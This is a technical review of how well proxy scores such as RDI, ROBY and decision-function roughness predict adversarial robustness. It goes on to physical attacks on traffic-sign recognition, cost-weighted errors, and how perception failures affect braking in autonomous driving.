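Song and colleagues tested both scores on 31 image networks from seven architectures, using PGD, two other gradient attacks and Square Attack, a random search that needs no gradients. Their published results also allow a comparison with a third score, ordinary accuracy. The table gives each score's Kendall rank correlation with mean accuracy under the four attacks. This correlation is the share of network pairs that a score orders correctly minus the share that it orders wrongly. The sign of ROBY is reversed so that a positive value always means agreement.

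| Dataset | RDI | ROBY | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.00 | −0.07 | −0.47 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1.00 | −0.07 | −0.47 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.07 | −0.20 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.90 |

RDI ordered all 81 pairs correctly, compared with 50 for ROBY and 49 for clean accuracy. On MNIST, ROBY ranked MobileNetV2 last of six networks, although it was the second most robust. On Fashion-MNIST, ROBY ranked the most robust network last. Clean accuracy can't explain RDI's success on the three easier datasets, because it tended to order the networks incorrectly there. On CIFAR-100, however, clean accuracy gave the same ranking as RDI.

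RDI took 4.4 seconds per network on average, about 30 times faster than PGD, which took 133 seconds. For AlexNet, a small network, RDI was only about three times faster. RDI was also about 25 times faster than ROBY on Tiny-ImageNet, because ROBY compares all 19,900 pairs of the dataset's 200 classes, while RDI compares each class with a single common centre. With ten classes, RDI and ROBY took almost the same time.

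### What a fair test of a proxy needs

ROBY ranked networks perfectly in one paper and almost randomly on some datasets in another. A fair test of a proxy needs strong attacks, a rank correlation that controls for clean accuracy, and many networks trained in different ways, including some not used to design the score.

A measure that works for one kind of network may fail across a more varied set. For *Fantastic Robustness Measures*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) trained 1,344 CIFAR-10 networks, varying eight settings that included the architecture, the training method, data augmentation and the use of extra data. They then tested how well various measures predicted the robust generalisation gap, the difference between robustness on training images and on test images. Boundary thickness had a correlation of only −0.02 across all the networks but worked well among those trained with standard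 adversarial training, the only kind used in earlier work that supported it. Conversely, a trend across all networks can disappear or reverse within each group. This is known as Simpson's paradox and may affect the augmentation experiment.

Research on ordinary generalisation went through a similar correction. Earlier studies had often used only a few networks, so *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019) compared 40 measures on more than 10,000. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) then judged 24 measures by their worst performance over a range of conditions, and none did better than chance.

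VC was tested on three networks and never used to rank them. The studies of ROBY and RDI compared about 30 networks each but ranked only the ordinarily trained ones. Each team attacked an ordinarily trained ResNet101 on MNIST with the same PGD settings, and the attack succeeded on 82% of images in one study and 51% in the other. That difference is larger than the range across Song and colleagues' six MNIST architectures, so one network per architecture is too few.

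Both teams computed their scores for adversarially trained networks. RDI was higher after adversarial training in almost every case. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that RDI can rank the trained networks. ROBY hardly changed. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training lowered it by 0.02 on average, while scores for the ordinary architectures ranged from 0.21 to 0.63. An ordinary ResNet101 therefore scores as more robust on ROBY than nine of the ten adversarially trained networks, which is almost certainly wrong.

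The attack also has to be strong. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) repeats the standard advice to adapt the attacks to the network, use several different kinds, and verify that they have converged. AutoAttack covers much of this by combining four attacks: two versions of PGD that adjust their own step sizes, one that looks for the nearest decision boundary, and Square Attack. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) describes a way to check an attack by measuring how close it comes to the best result from a set of attacks on the same network.

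Even a long PGD attack can distort a ranking. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tested two robust ImageNet networks on 1,000 images. Their accuracies were 48.4% and 46.0% under 100 steps of PGD, but 42.4% and 43.1% under AutoAttack. The difference under AutoAttack is only seven images, so the second network may not be more robust. But PGD overstated the first network's robustness by six points and the second's by about three, and errors of that size can easily reorder similar networks. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) adds that some pairs of networks swap ranks at larger radii, and that a high rank under one norm doesn't imply a high rank under another.

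RDI's perfect ranking looks much less impressive by this standard. On CIFAR-10, Song and colleagues allowed a perturbation of 0.1, more than three times the usual 8/255. Their networks still labelled 9% to 27% of images correctly under PGD, although other ordinary CIFAR-10 networks had a robust accuracy of 0.0% even at 8/255. The attack took ten steps of 0.0025, so it could move a pixel value at most 0.025 from its starting point, a quarter of the allowed amount. Square Attack succeeded more often than PGD on all six networks, which can be a sign of gradient masking, but the short steps are a likelier cause here. A converged attack might have left no differences in robust accuracy for RDI to rank. Hemmati and colleagues used only a one-step attack, which is weaker still.

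A tester can hold clean accuracy fixed by sorting networks into narrow bands of accuracy, computing the rank correlation within each band and averaging the results. Kim and colleagues did something similar with the loss under attack. The margin on attacked images had a correlation of 0.79 with the robust generalisation gap across all their networks, but 0.13 among networks with nearly the same loss. The correlation for the size of the loss gradient at unaltered images changed much less, from −0.42 to −0.35, so gradient size contained information that the loss did not. RDI does best by this standard on MNIST, where the six clean accuracies lie within 0.7 points of one another. VC can't meet the standard because it is meant to predict accuracy.

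The last requirement, testing on new networks, guards against choosing a formula that fits the original networks by chance. Chen and colleagues compared ROBY with its two components on 30 networks and recommended ROBY because it had the highest correlations on those same networks. Its weaker results in the later study are consistent with overfitting to those networks, although the two teams may also have implemented the score differently.

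RDI has had one partial test of this kind. *Auto-ART* reports a rank correlation of 0.82 between RDI and robust accuracy under AutoAttack for ten robust CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench. The attack is strong, and a buyer might choose between these networks. But the test used the distance between pairs of cluster centres instead of the distance from each centre to the common centre, so it supports the general idea more than RDI itself. Clean accuracy alone has a rank correlation of 0.64 with robust accuracy on the same networks, and ten networks are too few to measure how much RDI adds to clean accuracy.

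## Traffic signs: stickers, weather and costly confusions

Reading traffic signs is the driving task closest to the experiments on CIFAR-10. Software finds and crops a sign in the camera image, and a classifier labels the crop. Pavlitska, Lambing and Zöllner point out in *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2023) that only a camera can read a sign, so LiDAR, which measures distance with laser light, cannot correct a misreading.

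Searches of preprints and the wider web in December 2026 found no published study that computed decision-function roughness for a driving model and checked it against attacks. Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues tested the metric only on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Sutton and colleagues applied both random noise and attacks to pairs of GTSRB classes, but did not test whether one result predicts the other across networks.

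The evidence on traffic signs therefore bears on the assumptions testers make when they use roughness, not on the metric itself. They assume that small random noise is a fair substitute for the changes that signs undergo, and that every label change matters equally.

### Changes that random noise leaves out

In the published roughness experiments, the noise probably had an L2 length of 0.1. Ordinary changes to a sign are much larger. On a 32×32-pixel picture, a square sticker seven pixels wide covers about 5% of the area. If it moves each colour value beneath it by half the brightness range, the change has an L2 length of about 6 and an L∞ size 16 times the common radius of 8/255.

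Even a one-pixel shift can be a larger change in L2 length than the sticker. If a black bar 20 pixels high on a white background moves sideways by one pixel, it uncovers a column of pixels on one side and covers a column on the other. This changes 120 colour values by the full brightness range, which gives an L2 length of about 11, although a person would hardly notice. A slight rotation has a similar effect along most edges in a picture.

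Fog changes nearly every pixel, but in a coordinated way. Blending 20% light grey into a picture brightens dark areas, barely affects light ones and reduces contrast by a fifth. For a picture with values spread evenly from dark to bright, this change has an L2 length of about 4.6.

A larger radius would not solve the problem. A ball of radius 7 contains the sticker and the fog, but a tester who samples it at random will never draw either. Random noise with the same norm as the sticker's change shifts every value by about a tenth of the brightness range, whereas the sticker leaves 95% of the pixels unchanged and the fog shifts thousands of values together. Low roughness may be some evidence of stability under grain from a camera sensor in poor light, but it is very little evidence of stability under stickers or weather.

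Other attacks listed in the survey by Pavlitska and colleagues use shadows, imitation raindrops, a translucent film on the camera lens, and printing that makes a sign look different from different angles. Some attacks alter a logo or advertisement until a classifier labels it as a traffic sign. Roughness around pictures of real signs is irrelevant to these attacks, because the original picture contains no sign.

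### Stickers on signs

*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017) introduced RP2, the best-known sticker attack, which searches for a pattern of stickers that produces a chosen wrong label from many distances and angles. Black and white stickers on a real stop sign produced the chosen label in all laboratory images and in 84.8% of video frames from a moving vehicle.

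Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, asked whether defences against small-norm attacks also work against stickers. They used LISA, a dataset of US road signs, and simulated the stickers on 40 pictures of stop signs. Two of the networks used the standard defences of adversarial training and randomised smoothing. The small-norm attacks in the table took 20 steps at an L∞ radius of 8/255 or an L2 radius of 0.5, and the sticker attack took 1,000 steps.

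| Defence | All signs, no attack | All signs, small-norm attack | Stop signs, stickers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.7% | 24.7% (L∞), 61.7% (L2) | 25% |
| Adversarial training | 97.0% | 86.8% (L∞) | 42.5% |
| Randomised smoothing | 98.2% | 89.1% (L2) | 62.5% |
| Training on occluded signs | 92.5% | Not reported | 90.5% |

Adversarial training raised accuracy under the L∞ attack by 62 points, but under the sticker attack it led to only seven more of the 40 signs being classified correctly. The smoothed classifier is especially relevant to roughness, because a little random noise should rarely change its majority vote. It still misread more than a third of the stop signs.

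The most successful defence trained the network on a change that resembles a sticker. For each training picture, Wu and colleagues slid a grey square over the sign to find the position that raised the loss most, then ran PGD on the pixels inside the square, with almost no limit on how much their values could change. This training lowered accuracy on unaltered signs by six percentage points and worked less well against larger changes. In a separate test on the full range of signs, with an attacker's patch covering a quarter of the picture, a similarly trained network classified 59% correctly, compared with 41% after adversarial training and 22% with no defence.

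These figures may not carry over to other networks. Wu and colleagues used the small network from the original LISA sticker experiments. In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines*, Pavlitska, Müller and Zöllner (2024) found it the easiest of eight architectures to fool. They also printed altered stop signs, pinned them to a wall and moved a camera towards them. With the less conspicuous alterations, the attack succeeded 100% of the time on the small network, 52% on a larger one and never on a third, although all three had read more than 99.7% of unaltered test signs correctly. An attack counted as successful only if the network gave the attacker's chosen label, so the third network may still have misread the signs.

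A physical test from August 2026 used a different defence. In *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles*, MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé (2026) trained networks to match each picture's features to a written description of the sign, without using any attacked images. They then attached two printed strips to a real Speed Limit 35 sign, covering about 19% of its surface, and photographed it from 76, 203, 292 and 458 centimetres. Four networks with ordinary training read the sign correctly in 6 of 16 cases, and the same four architectures with the new training did so in 12.

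This is weak evidence for the defence. Even if the 16 cases were independent, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 7% of the time. They are not independent, because the four networks judged the same sign at the same distances. The team's larger digital tests of RP2 show much smaller gains, between 1.9 and 7.9 percentage points, compared with 37.5 in the physical test. The team also designed the strips against other networks, so an attacker who adapted them to the defended networks might succeed more often.

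In the digital tests on GTSRB, training on blurred or noisy pictures reduced accuracy under shadow attacks by 13 to 23 points in all four architectures. Noise may not be the cause, because dropout and softened training labels also reduced this accuracy in all four. One might expect training on such pictures to lower roughness, but MohajerAnsari and colleagues did not measure how often random noise changed the networks' labels, so the link to roughness remains untested.

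### Testing named changes

A tester can apply changes that a sign might really undergo instead of random noise. Berghoff, Bielik and colleagues (2021) tested two GTSRB networks this way in *Robustness testing of AI systems*. Their changes included rotation, shifting and rescaling, which imitate a change of camera position, as well as blur, stickers and adjustments to brightness and colour.

For each kind of change, they set a range, such as rotations of up to 15 degrees, and searched it for any setting that made the network misclassify the sign. The robustness score is the share of correctly classified pictures for which they found no such setting. As with prediction-change risk, a single failure counts against a picture.

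Both networks scored at least 93.9% under Gaussian noise, rotation, and simple changes in brightness and hue. Under L∞ changes, the smaller network (97.4% ordinary accuracy) kept its label on only about half of the images, and the larger one (99.0%) on almost none. This is the closest published result to the missing experiment. Both networks looked safe under noise, and the noise results didn't reveal the large difference between them. But two networks are too few to establish how well noise ranks sign classifiers in general, and these two took input images of very different sizes, which itself affects the gap between random and adversarial changes.

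Both networks also did worse on more realistic versions of a change. They became much more brittle when brightness could vary across the sign, as it does when part of the sign reflects sunlight. They scored very low when a single sticker could vary in position, size and angle.

Combining changes exposed further errors. One reported score was 94.7% for shifting and 93.0% for rescaling, but 85.5% for the two together. Shifting alone caused errors on 5.3% of the pictures and rescaling alone on 7.0%, so at most 12.3% failed under one or the other. The combination caused errors on 14.5%, so at least 2.2% of the pictures failed only when both changes were applied. A tester who checks one change at a time would miss these errors.

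Berghoff and colleagues expect manufacturers' networks to be more robust on average than theirs, which they trained with very limited resources. Their method still gives an engineer more information than a single roughness value does. By inspecting the failures, they could identify conditions such as direct sunlight and very low brightness, which suggest what pictures to add to the training data.

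### Which signs a network confuses

Roughness also doesn't measure which label replaces the original. *Deep Learning Classifiers for Automated Driving* (Agarwal, Dorociak and Rettberg, 2021) presents a way to predict which classes a network will confuse from its training images alone. GTSRB has 43 classes, so there are 43 × 42 = 1,806 ways to mistake one class for another.

They collected the network's 43 scores for every training image of a class and fitted a multivariate normal distribution to them, with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. They then measured the distance between each pair of classes a and b as

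d = ⅛(μₐ − μ_b)ᵀ Σ̄⁻¹ (μₐ − μ_b) + ½ ln(|Σ̄| / √(|Σₐ||Σ_b|)),

where Σ̄ is the average of the two covariance matrices and |·| is the determinant. The distance is small when the two clouds of scores overlap. The pair's vulnerability is 1 − d/d_max, where d_max is the largest distance between any two classes. Agarwal and colleagues ranked a confusion as high if its vulnerability was in the top quarter of all 1,806, low if it was in the bottom quarter, and moderate otherwise.

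The network classified 96.12% of 10,000 test images correctly, making 388 errors. The researchers then altered the same images in four ways, choosing the strength at random for each image.

| Test images | Errors | Low | Moderate | High | Share ranked high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 388 | 1 | 103 | 284 | 73% |
| Contrast | 415 | 4 | 112 | 299 | 72% |
| Blur | 565 | 2 | 138 | 425 | 75% |
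| Brightness | 704 | 15 | 156 | 533 | 76% |
| Gaussian noise | 788 | 27 | 197 | 564 | 72% |

Nearly three quarters of the errors fell in the top group, compared with the roughly one quarter expected if the ranking were uninformative. This share hardly changed when noise doubled the number of errors, so the network's errors are fairly predictable, at least under random changes. An attacker who chooses which wrong label the network gives need not follow the same pattern. Noise also raised the number of errors in the bottom group from 1 to 27, so changes to the image can produce confusions that almost never appear in ordinary testing.

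The ranking orders confusions by how likely they are, not by how much harm they could do. The network misread danger signs (triangles with red borders) as other danger signs more often than as any other type. Many of those errors may be mild, but speed limit signs also share a shape and colours, and reading 30 as 80 is serious.

Agarwal and colleagues' safeguard has a related weakness. They added separate networks for a sign's shape, colours and type, and withheld a decision whenever these disagreed with the main network. This cut the error rate among images that still received a label from 3.88% to 0.69%, but left 5.6% of all images undecided. The check caught 94% of the errors ranked moderate but only 79% of those ranked high. Of the 65 errors that remained, 59 were between classes that the network treated as similar.

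### Weighting label changes by cost

Decision-function roughness counts each misreading of a sign as one label change, regardless of its consequences. If a classifier mistakes a warning about children for a warning about pedestrians, the output still indicates that people may be on the road, but if it mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit, the vehicle may enter a junction without stopping.

*Symbolic Perception Risk in Autonomous Driving* (2023) assigns a cost to each possible confusion, based on potential fines and vehicle damage. For example, reading a speed limit as a stop sign costs more than reading it as a construction sign. The costs depend on the user, and mistaking one sign for another can cost more or less than the reverse, so a tester can't derive the costs from Agarwal and colleagues' similarity measure, which is symmetric.

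A tester could adapt the roughness formula to include both realistic changes and costs:

K = (1/s) Σᵢ (1/n) Σⱼ C(yᵢ, f(Tᵢⱼ(xᵢ))).

Here yᵢ is the true class of picture xᵢ, and each Tᵢⱼ is a randomly chosen physical change, such as fog or a sticker. C(a, b) is the penalty for reading sign a as sign b, which is zero when a and b are the same. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) defines a similar measure for any probability distribution of changes, but counts all errors equally.

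Weighting errors by K can reverse the ranking of two networks. Suppose that network A misreads 10 of every 1,000 altered pictures, always mistaking one danger sign for another, and that network B misreads two, always mistaking a stop sign for a speed limit. If K gives the first kind of error a penalty of 1 and the second a penalty of 50, the average penalty is 0.01 for A and 0.1 for B. A makes five times as many errors, but B's average penalty is ten times as high. B would still rank better if the penalty for the stop-sign error were less than five times the penalty for the danger-sign error, so the tester should report how the result depends on the chosen penalties.

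Unlike roughness, K needs human labels, because the seriousness of an error depends on which sign is really there. The tester must also decide how often each change occurs. If a network misreads half of all foggy pictures, fog adds 0.5 percentage points to the error rate when 1% of the samples are foggy and 5 points when 10% are.

Testing for rare but serious errors also requires far more pictures. Suppose a tester assigns a penalty of 100 to reading a stop sign as a speed limit, and wants to show that this error adds less than 0.01 to the average penalty for stop signs. The error must then occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 pictures of stop signs. To establish that with 95% confidence, the tester needs about 30,000 different pictures of stop signs with no such error, which is more than twice the 12,630 pictures in the entire GTSRB test set.

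Low average cost doesn't imply low cost under attack. *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (2018) compared three ways of training a classifier. Training that accounted for cost but not attacks gave the lowest cost without an attack, 0.016, but a cost of 85.2 under attack. Training against attacks in general gave a cost of 0.252 without an attack and 1.98 under attack, and training specifically against costly attacks gave 0.060 and 0.92. On GTSRB itself, *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) reports accuracy and a safety score for three networks, and both measures fell sharply under PGD at a radius of 0.05.

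A guarantee can also be more useful when it covers only the costly confusions. *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing* (2023) applies randomised smoothing in this way. Suppose that 60% of the noisy copies of a danger sign receive the correct label, 38% receive another danger label, and no speed-limit label is given to more than 2%. With σ = 0.25, the formula from Cohen and colleagues guarantees an unchanged label only within an L2 radius of 0.07. But if we compare the correct label only with the speed limits, the same formula guarantees that no speed limit can become the predicted label within a radius of 0.29. The guarantee still covers only small L2 changes, so it does not extend to stickers.

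### What random stickers miss

The average case and the worst case differ for realistic stickers, as they do for noise. In *Traffic Sign Classifiers Under Physical World Realistic Sticker Occlusions*, Bayzidi, Smajic and colleagues (2022) tested 11 GTSRB networks with the kind of stickers that vandals put on signs. Up to five stickers in random positions, covering as much as 20% of the sign, barely reduced accuracy.

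To find harmful positions, they then tried each available sticker in 100 random places on the sign and kept the sticker and place that raised the average loss most. They repeated this for the next sticker, with the earlier ones still on the sign. They put the resulting arrangements on real signs and filmed the signs with a phone on a dashboard while driving towards them from 50 metres. The table gives accuracy on the video frames, averaged over two or three networks per sign, and includes the older RP2 attack for comparison.

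| Sign | No stickers | RP2 | Ordinary stickers, searched positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h limit | 97.85% | 29.22% | 0.71% |
| Yield | 100% | 67.12% | 2.59% |
| Stop | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| No entry | 99.64% | 71.95% | 5.15% |
| Children crossing | 100% | 1.13% | 0.70% |

Stickers placed at random and stickers placed by a search can come from the same collection and cover similar areas, but the search keeps the worst position, while an average combines it with less harmful ones. A tester who has already sampled 100 arrangements can report the worst one as well as the average without running more tests.

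The attacker also does not need access to the vehicle's network. In digital tests, arrangements chosen to fool one ResNet-18 reduced the average accuracy of all 11 networks to 30%.

Some of these errors are weak evidence about the classifier's smoothness. Only the 3 distinguishes a 30 km/h sign from a 20 or 80 km/h sign, so a sticker that hides it may make the limit impossible to read from the image. A robust system should then abstain, but neither roughness nor K rewards this unless the tester gives abstention its own penalty. The stop sign was probably harder to disguise because no other sign in GTSRB is an octagon.

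Even a score that keeps the worst sample covers only the changes the tester included, so one based on stickers and fog would not measure the effect of projected light or shadows. In the GTSRB tests by MohajerAnsari and colleagues, an ordinarily trained ResNet-18 read 96% of unaltered signs correctly, but only 76% under projected-light attacks and 61% under shadow attacks.

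## From a label to a braking decision

Every GTSRB image already has a sign in the middle, so a network only has to choose the sign's label. A vehicle's software must first find the sign in a much wider camera image. It uses an object detector, a network that draws a box around each object it finds and gives the box a class and a confidence between 0 and 1. A tracker links the boxes across successive frames, so the software retains information from earlier frames, and a planner decides whether to brake.

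Decision-function roughness covers only the choice of label, so it leaves out cases where the detector misses the sign altogether. A tester could extend the metric by counting every noisy copy in which this happens. The score would still be insufficient for judging braking, because it would describe single frames, and braking depends on a sequence of frames and on whether the system recognizes the sign in time.

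### Twenty frames of one sign

Suppose a detector misses stop signs in 10% of frames, and the camera captures 20 frames of a sign while there is still time to stop. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing the sign in all 20 frames is 1 in 10²⁰. If the detector instead detects a given sign in either every frame or none, the chance is 10%.

Real detectors fall between these extremes. For example, 1% of signs may be so faded that the detector always misses them, while it misses the others independently in 9.1% of frames. The average miss rate is still 10%, but the chance of missing a sign in all 20 frames is now 1%.

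A sticker, a branch or a low sun can affect every frame of an approach, so the errors it causes can persist, but most sensor noise changes from frame to frame. If noise alone gave a sign the wrong label in 10% of frames, independently, the wrong label would appear in a majority of the 20 frames in fewer than one in a million approaches. Roughness therefore measures the kind of error that a tracker can most easily remove.

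### Gaps and lost tracks

In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) calculated how many missed frames could cause a crash when a vehicle travelling at up to 40 km/h approaches a stopped car. The vehicle's LiDAR detector processes ten frames per second, and its tracker drops the car after nine consecutive misses. In the worst case, five more missed frames interrupt braking for long enough to make a collision unavoidable. The approach lasts at most 55 frames, so a crash requires at least 14 misses out of 55.

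In 1,479 frames of ordinary traffic, the detector missed the car ahead 5.2% of the time. Salay and colleagues used 6.7% to allow for sampling error. At that rate, the chance of 14 or more misses is about 1 in 87,000 if misses are independent. At 5.2%, it would be about 1 in 1.7 million, so a small error in the per-frame rate can change the result by a factor of about 20.

Whether misses are independent of each other matters even more. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that if a car looks unusual, a detector that misses it once will probably keep missing it. If one stopped car in 1,000 were invisible to the detector, the chance of a dangerous sequence of misses would be at least 1 in 1,000.

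The length of a gap in detection can matter more than the total number of missed detections. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues, 2020) tested a real driving program in a simulator by hiding the vehicle ahead for random intervals. Collisions became rarer as the share of frames with a detection rose to about 75%, but not beyond that. The length of the longest gap had a much stronger effect. Even with a low detection rate, the program could avoid a collision if every gap was short.

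In another scenario, the program detected a pedestrian crossing the road in every frame, but sometimes treated them as a new obstacle. As the probability of treating them as new approached one half, the program could no longer estimate their speed and did not brake. A similar failure preceded the fatal Uber test-vehicle crash of March 2018. According to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), the system detected the pedestrian about six seconds before the collision, but kept switching between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "unknown", and never produced a reasonable plan to avoid them. Label changes can be dangerous even when detection never fails. Testers can count label changes directly in recorded video, which includes real differences between frames that random noise leaves out.

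A tracker's memory can also protect the vehicle. *SoK* (2022) simulated three attacks that hide stop signs from a detector, at speeds from 10 to 30 mph. One hid the sign in more than 90% of frames within 10 metres, but made the vehicle cross the stop line only at 10 mph, and the other two never made it cross. The tracker had already registered the sign from farther away, and usually kept it in memory until the vehicle stopped. But an attacker can plan for this. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) introduced an attack that accounts for the vehicle's motion and the rest of its software, which raised the rate of traffic violations by around 70%.

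### Recognising a stop sign in time

A team from NIST, the US standards institute, tested whether detectors recognise a stop sign early enough. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, calculate the stopping distance in metres as

D = s·r/3.6 + s²/(250f),

where s is the speed in km/h, r is the reaction time in seconds and f is the friction between tyres and road. The first term is the distance covered before braking begins, and the second is the braking distance. At 30 mph (48.29 km/h) with a one-second reaction, D is 25.84 metres on dry asphalt (f = 0.75) and 50.72 metres on wet asphalt (f = 0.25).

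They ran five detectors on the same images: YOLOv8, YOLOv9, two versions of DETR, and RT-DETR. All five were trained on the same collection of everyday photographs. For each frame, they recorded each detector's confidence that a stop sign was present, set values below 0.20 to zero, and computed the mean and standard deviation of the five values.

The "safety quadrant" is a region on a graph of the detectors' mean confidence against distance from the sign. It covers mean confidence of at least 0.75 at distances greater than the vehicle's stopping distance. Once the mean enters this region, it must stay above 0.75 as the vehicle approaches, because a sudden drop could make the planner stop braking.

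Most of the tests were run at 30 mph in CARLA, a driving simulator. The first set had 972 scenarios, which combined three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun height and sun direction with four levels of occlusion. The second set had 1,056 scenarios with more extreme weather and more kinds of obstruction, including trees, graffiti and altered signs. In clear weather with no obstruction, mean confidence passed 0.75 well before the stopping distance and kept rising, while the spread between detectors narrowed.

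Fog and a low sun had a greater effect than the other weather conditions. YOLOv8's confidence fell at every level of occlusion as fog thickened, and it varied most in dense fog at night. Occlusion delayed recognition further. The table shows seven of the team's case studies. The stopping distance in the experiments was 25.55 metres, slightly less than in the worked example.

| Conditions | Mean confidence at 25.55 m | Distance at which it settled above 0.75 |
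|---|---|---|
| Clear day, ambulance partly hiding the sign | About 0 | 13.5 m |
| Rainy night, ambulance | About 0 | 12.5 m |
| Rainy day, ambulance | 0.05 | 11–12 m |
| Night with cloud, rain and fog, ambulance | About 0 | 11–12 m |
| Heavy rain, fog and low sun, tree | 0.70 | 8 m |
| Clear day, altered sign | 0.40 | 8 m |
| Dense fog and low sun, altered sign | 0.02 | 11–12 m |

The delay in the first case is serious. At 30 mph, a vehicle covers 13.4 metres during a one-second reaction. If it recognises the sign from 13.5 metres away, it starts braking as it reaches the sign and stops about 12 metres beyond it.

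The tree case shows why a single reading is not enough. Mean confidence was almost high enough at the stopping distance and exceeded 0.75 at 19.55 metres. It then dropped sharply and did not settle until about 8 metres.

The team also made two runs with a test vehicle under human control, with a person standing partly in front of the sign. At 10 mph, mean confidence stayed above 0.75 from about 28 to 12 metres, then fell from 0.85 to 0.15 at about 10 metres. It recovered at 7 metres, just before the vehicle reached its stopping distance of about 6 metres. At 25 mph, mean confidence was still zero at the stopping distance of 19 metres and did not pass 0.75 until about 13 metres.

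These results show that a detector's confidence can rise late or collapse, but Vassilev and colleagues don't report how many of the 2,028 simulated scenarios failed. They also used the dry stopping distance in rain, so some wet-road scenarios that passed might fail at the correct distance. However, the 0.75 threshold is strict for the mean confidence of five detectors. If four detectors each have a confidence of 0.93 and the fifth misses the sign, the mean is only 0.744, even though a vehicle using one of the four could still recognise the sign in time.

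### Disagreement is different from roughness

The standard deviation in the NIST study measures how much different models' outputs vary on the same image, whereas roughness measures how much one model's output varies across neighbouring images. Five identical copies of a very rough network would have a standard deviation of zero on every image, and five perfectly smooth networks could still give five different outputs for the same image.

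Low disagreement can also mean that every detector is wrong. The standard deviation is 0.44 if three detectors have a confidence of 0.9 and two have zero, but it is zero if all five miss the sign, as it was at the stopping distance in the 25 mph run. Vassilev and colleagues therefore treat a low standard deviation together with a low mean confidence as an indication of failure. Roughness has the same weakness, because a detector that misses a sign in every noisy copy gets a perfect score for stability.

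### Component failures and driving failures

An error in one component may not affect how the vehicle drives. *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems* (Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco, 2025) collects 38 types of image perturbation from earlier research. They fall into eight groups: noise, blur, weather, distortion, geometric changes such as rotation, overlaid patterns, colour changes, and changes made by generative models. The paper tests 32 of these types at five strengths, leaving out those that made the road scene invalid or took too long to compute.

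They used two driver-assistance systems. SegFormer, tested on stored images, assigns a class such as "road" or "vehicle" to every pixel. Its score is the overlap between the predicted and true areas of a class, divided by the total area they cover together, averaged over the classes. DAVE-2 turns camera images into steering and throttle commands. It drove on ten roads in each of two simulators, Udacity and Donkey Car, with 50 drives per perturbation in each.

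| Perturbation | SegFormer score | Successful drives, Udacity | Successful drives, Donkey Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 100% | 100% |
| Impulse noise | 0.41 | 96% | 100% |
| Gaussian noise | 0.43 | 86% | 98% |
| False colour | 0.50 | 24% | 82% |
| Snow | 0.64 | 30% | 96% |
| Black patches | 0.65 | 58% | 66% |
| Contrast | 0.66 | 90% | 52% |

Among these examples, noise damaged SegFormer's results the most but had little effect on whether DAVE-2 completed the road. Snow barely affected SegFormer but caused 35 of the 50 Udacity drives to fail. Across all 31 perturbations with results for both systems, the rank correlation between SegFormer's score and successful drives is about 0.05 in Udacity and −0.3 in Donkey Car. SegFormer's results therefore did not help predict which perturbations would make DAVE-2 fail.

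However, this comparison changes two things, because SegFormer and DAVE-2 are different networks with different tasks. A stronger test would use the same network on stored images and on the road. Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026), in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, did this with a Volkswagen Passat on a 450-metre street. They measured how much each perturbation changed a camera network's steering commands on recorded images, then applied the perturbations to the live camera while the network drove at 20 km/h.

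Steering errors on the recorded images were a good guide to the worst perturbations. The four with the largest average errors all caused failures at the three highest strengths. Among the others, the errors were a poor guide. A glass-like blur had an average squared error of only 0.23 but made the car oversteer off its path at the three highest strengths. Simulated raindrops had an error of 0.80, yet the car completed the route with the raindrops at full strength. The results include only one outcome per strength, so chance could explain some of these reversals.

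Lambertenghi and colleagues found a similar mismatch in a separate driving system that used LiDAR. Impulse noise left 96% of the original detections intact on average, but the car failed at all three noise strengths. Randomly removing LiDAR points left only 74% intact, yet the car completed the route at the highest strength. During the drives, the detector sometimes lost nearby vehicles for a few frames. The team suggests that these gaps were enough to cause collisions, even though detection rates averaged over a whole drive stayed high.

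### When the output is a distance

Some perception networks return a number, such as the distance to the car ahead. There is then no decision boundary, so label-change rates are undefined. A tester can instead count how often noise changes the estimate by more than a tolerance τ:

r(g, ε, τ) = (1/s) Σᵢ (1/n) Σⱼ 1[|g(yᵢⱼ) − g(xᵢ)| > τ],

where g is the network's distance estimate and yᵢⱼ is a noisy copy of image xᵢ. The tolerance should depend on the distance, because an error of five metres matters more at 20 metres than at 80. Slope carries over without modification, as the change in estimated metres per unit of change in the image.

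*Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested attacks on the distance estimates of OpenPilot, a commercial driver-assistance program. The attacks altered only the part of each video frame that showed the car ahead. The table gives the average error in metres. Auto-PGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, and CAP-Attack updates its perturbation from frame to frame.

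| Perturbation | Car within 20 m | Car at 60–80 m |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| Fast gradient sign method | 18.34 | 4.65 |
| CAP-Attack | 29.62 | 6.83 |
| Auto-PGD | 34.45 | 8.49 |

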